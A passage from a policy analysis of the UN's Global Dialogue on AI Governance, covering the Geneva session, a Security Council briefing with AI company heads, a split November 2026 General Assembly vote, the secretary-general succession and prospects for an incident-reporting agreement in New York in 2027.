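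| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Systems that nobody can show to be safe or monitor properly | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks, fast incident reporting, secure channels for sharing threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Biological weapons, loss of control | Narrow agreements that every country can support, and ways to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments |

The scientist and the company heads agreed to a striking extent, above all on reporting incidents. There is good reason to be suspicious of the executives. Altman's company had taken 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it knew of, though no law stopped it from reporting sooner. A company may also prefer one mild international standard to many strict national ones. But Altman and Amodei asked, in front of Kratsios, for more international machinery than their own government would accept.

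A briefing does not commit the Council to anything, and either the United States or China can veto any resolution that might follow. Unlike the Dialogue, the Council could oblige every state to act, but for now it is less likely to reach agreement.

The meeting is relevant to the universal forum mainly because of Amodei's first suggestion, for which he gave the example of an agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons. Nearly every state has already renounced such weapons by treaty, so governments would give up almost nothing by promising not to make them with AI. A sceptic would call the promise worthless for that reason, but it would be more useful if governments also agreed to require developers to test whether their models help people make such weapons. This would add a new duty to an existing ban without requiring agreement about chips, human rights or the place of the UN.

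### Complaints about the forum, and the replies

The most common complaint about the Dialogue is that it does not require anyone to do anything. Aneja and Gupta add that researchers and affected communities had documented many of the harms discussed in Geneva long before, so discussing them further achieves little. They want the forum to separate questions that still need debate from well-established harms, and to set expectations for dealing with those harms, including mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines.

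Supporters reply that talk comes before law, and space law is an example. In December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a non-binding declaration of principles for the use of space, and just over three years later the Outer Space Treaty turned most of it into law. But Washington and Moscow had already decided that they wanted rules for space, and the Assembly broadened support for their understanding. Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014 and have produced no treaty, because several military powers do not want one. Talks seem to lead to law when the states that would be most restricted are willing, and can otherwise go on for a very long time.

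A modest agreement on cybersecurity may be a better guide to what the Dialogue could do. In a UN working group open to every member state, governments agreed by consensus to set up a directory of officials whom other states can contact about a cyberattack. The directory opened in 2024, while Russia was at war in Ukraine and on very bad terms with most Western governments. The United States, China and Russia could all accept it because it favoured none of them.

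Supporters also argue that a universal body can serve smaller ones. One participant at the Brookings meeting thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, which is close to the idea of a Dialogue of Dialogues. A study that experts discussed at a side event in Geneva gives this argument some support. It examined how eight powers approach extreme AI risks: the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's Geneva office reports that the study found common ground on ways of measuring frontier models, evaluation before release, safety testing, protection of model weights and incident reporting.

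None of these five subjects appears in the co-chairs' four areas of convergence. If the study is right, the overlap among the eight powers is considerably more specific than the convergence the forum recorded. The eight had not negotiated anything, and similar domestic policies do not show that they would accept a shared rule. Still, the study suggests that the Geneva summary understates what might be possible, and that somebody should put a draft based on the overlap to all 193 states.

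Time is the most practical difficulty. In Geneva the organisers fitted the Panel's presentation, four broad themes and the session on other AI initiatives into two days. If each of 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes, the speeches alone would have taken more than eight hours. Some participants at the Brookings meeting found the discussion abstract, as might be expected with such a broad agenda.

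The General Assembly gave the Panel three years but has scheduled only one more session of the Dialogue. The resolution mentions a yearly meeting, so a third is possible, but it leaves the future of both bodies to the review of the Global Digital Compact. That uncertainty weakens the co-chairs, because a government that dislikes a proposal can wait to see whether the forum survives.

Civil society's role is harder to judge. Civil society groups sent the most written submissions, but Aneja and Gupta think this is not enough because officials still decide what happens to the evidence. They propose formal ways for community evidence to shape the agenda, and regular regional meetings with their own funding. The civil society groups' joint report made the smaller request that the next co-chairs attend the Internet Governance Forum to consult more widely. The Group of 77 wants governments to stay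 in charge, and many of its members would resist a stronger role for groups outside government. Organisers could grant the joint report's request next year without reopening that dispute.

In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026), written before the Geneva meeting, three specialists at AI Safety Asia called for the meeting to end with a short list of workstreams, named people from different regions to lead them, a reporting cycle, and a formal route for evidence from outside government. They also wanted a standing group on catastrophic risk, in which developing countries would help write the risk frameworks. The meeting mostly failed to meet these aims. It took in plenty of outside evidence and ended with a published summary, but it does not appear to have set up working groups or named anyone to lead them.

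### From consensus to a split vote

In November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution whose title expresses support for the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly had created both by consensus fifteen months earlier.

Russian accounts of the 79 to 57 vote report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, reports 47. The higher figure is probably more accurate. By either count, more states opposed the text or abstained than voted for it.

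| Date | Text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | First resolution on AI, drafted by the United States | Consensus |
| August 2025 | Creation of the Panel and the Dialogue | Consensus |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| September 2026 | Summary of the Geneva Dialogue | Co-chairs' own text, no vote |
| November 2026 | Russian draft supporting both bodies | 79 to 57 in committee, with 47 abstentions |

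The United States and the EU both objected in November. Moscow presented the vote as a defeat for Western obstruction. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) quotes a Russian diplomat saying the draft appealed to governments that do not want "a handful of states and corporations" to control how they develop. Some of the opposition was probably directed as much at the sponsors, who included North Korea and Belarus, as at the text. The draft also confirmed a central role for the UN, which Washington would have opposed whoever wrote the draft.

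China, India and Brazil all voted in favour. India belongs to Pax Silica, so the vote did not simply follow the two coalitions. The vote also shows that the Assembly's consensus on AI was about procedure. States agreed to create a panel and hold a meeting, but they divided over a text on who should share technology with whom. The same question underlies the first two areas of convergence from Geneva. Every member state belongs to the Second Committee, so the draft will probably also pass in the full Assembly in December, but it cannot oblige any company or government to share anything.

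The UN may also begin 2027 without a secretary-general. Guterres leaves office on 31 December. By 2 December the Security Council had held ten informal polls without choosing a successor, and Guterres called it "absolutely essential" to find one as soon as possible, according to dnoticias.pt's *Guterres considera "absolutamente essencial" rápida selecção de sucessor* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth poll with eleven votes in favour and four against, the Greek site enikos.gr reports. Two of the five permanent members voted against her in the ninth poll, and a vote against her by any one of them would block her in a formal vote.

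The UN Charter does not automatically extend a Secretary-General's term or provide an automatic successor, as the Cypriot newspaper Politis explains, so the post could fall vacant on 1 January. Patrika's *UN को नहीं मिल रहा नया बॉस!* reports that Guterres has declined to stay on in the interim.

A vacancy would not stop the New York Dialogue, because the president of the General Assembly has already appointed its co-chairs. It would hurt the projects that Guterres has personally pushed, chiefly the Global Fund, the network of centres and the child safety pledge. These depend on someone calling governments and companies, and his successor may have other priorities.

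### What New York would have to produce

Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, the new co-chairs, have until the session on 3 and 4 May 2027 to consult governments on "common understandings". Joris de Mooij writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that the review of the Global Digital Compact, which will receive the result, is scheduled for September 2027, about four months after the session. De Mooij wants the co-chairs to use the Panel's findings to choose their themes. The Panel plans briefs on child safety, the environment and how well different rules work, as well as its next annual report.

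Governments show little sign of taking up the full roadmap with six annexes that he and Camelli proposed in January 2026, so it is almost certainly out of reach for May. A fairer test is whether the agreed text gives governments at least one new task with a date, and whether the United States and China both let it pass.

Incident reporting is the best candidate. Bengio and Altman both called for it at the Security Council, the study of eight powers found common ground on it, and Washington and Beijing have promised to set up a channel of their own. A useful text would commit each state to name, by the end of 2027, an office that can receive reports of AI incidents at any hour, and would define what counts as an incident. A ministry in Lomé could then send a report to an office in Washington, and OpenAI could send one to an office in Lomé. If the text said only that states "recognise the importance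 of cooperation on AI incidents", every government could accept it and change nothing. The cyber directory shows that rivals can agree to name contact offices. The definition would be harder to agree on, because an American official might see it as the start of a duty to report, which Congress has not created.

The second version would count as success, even though it would not limit any models or require inspections of data centres, and so would fall far short of what supporters of binding controls want. An agreement to test models for help with biological weapons would be a greater success, but it would require Washington to ask its companies for something that the June executive order left voluntary.

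Failure could take several forms, some less obvious than others. The co-chairs might publish another summary in their own names because governments could not agree on a text. Governments might agree on a text that only repeats the four areas from Geneva, which would let the forum continue but support its critics. A majority might also pass a stronger text by vote, as in November. That would be the worst result for supporters of universality, because a rule on frontier AI that the United States had voted against would leave out most of the companies it is meant for.

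The non-proliferation treaty has survived three failed review conferences in a row because its obligations stay in force regardless of the outcome. The Global Dialogue has no such obligations. If Williams and Cha do not secure common understandings, the Assembly will have little of substance to review, and a government that wants to close the forum can easily argue that two sessions were enough.
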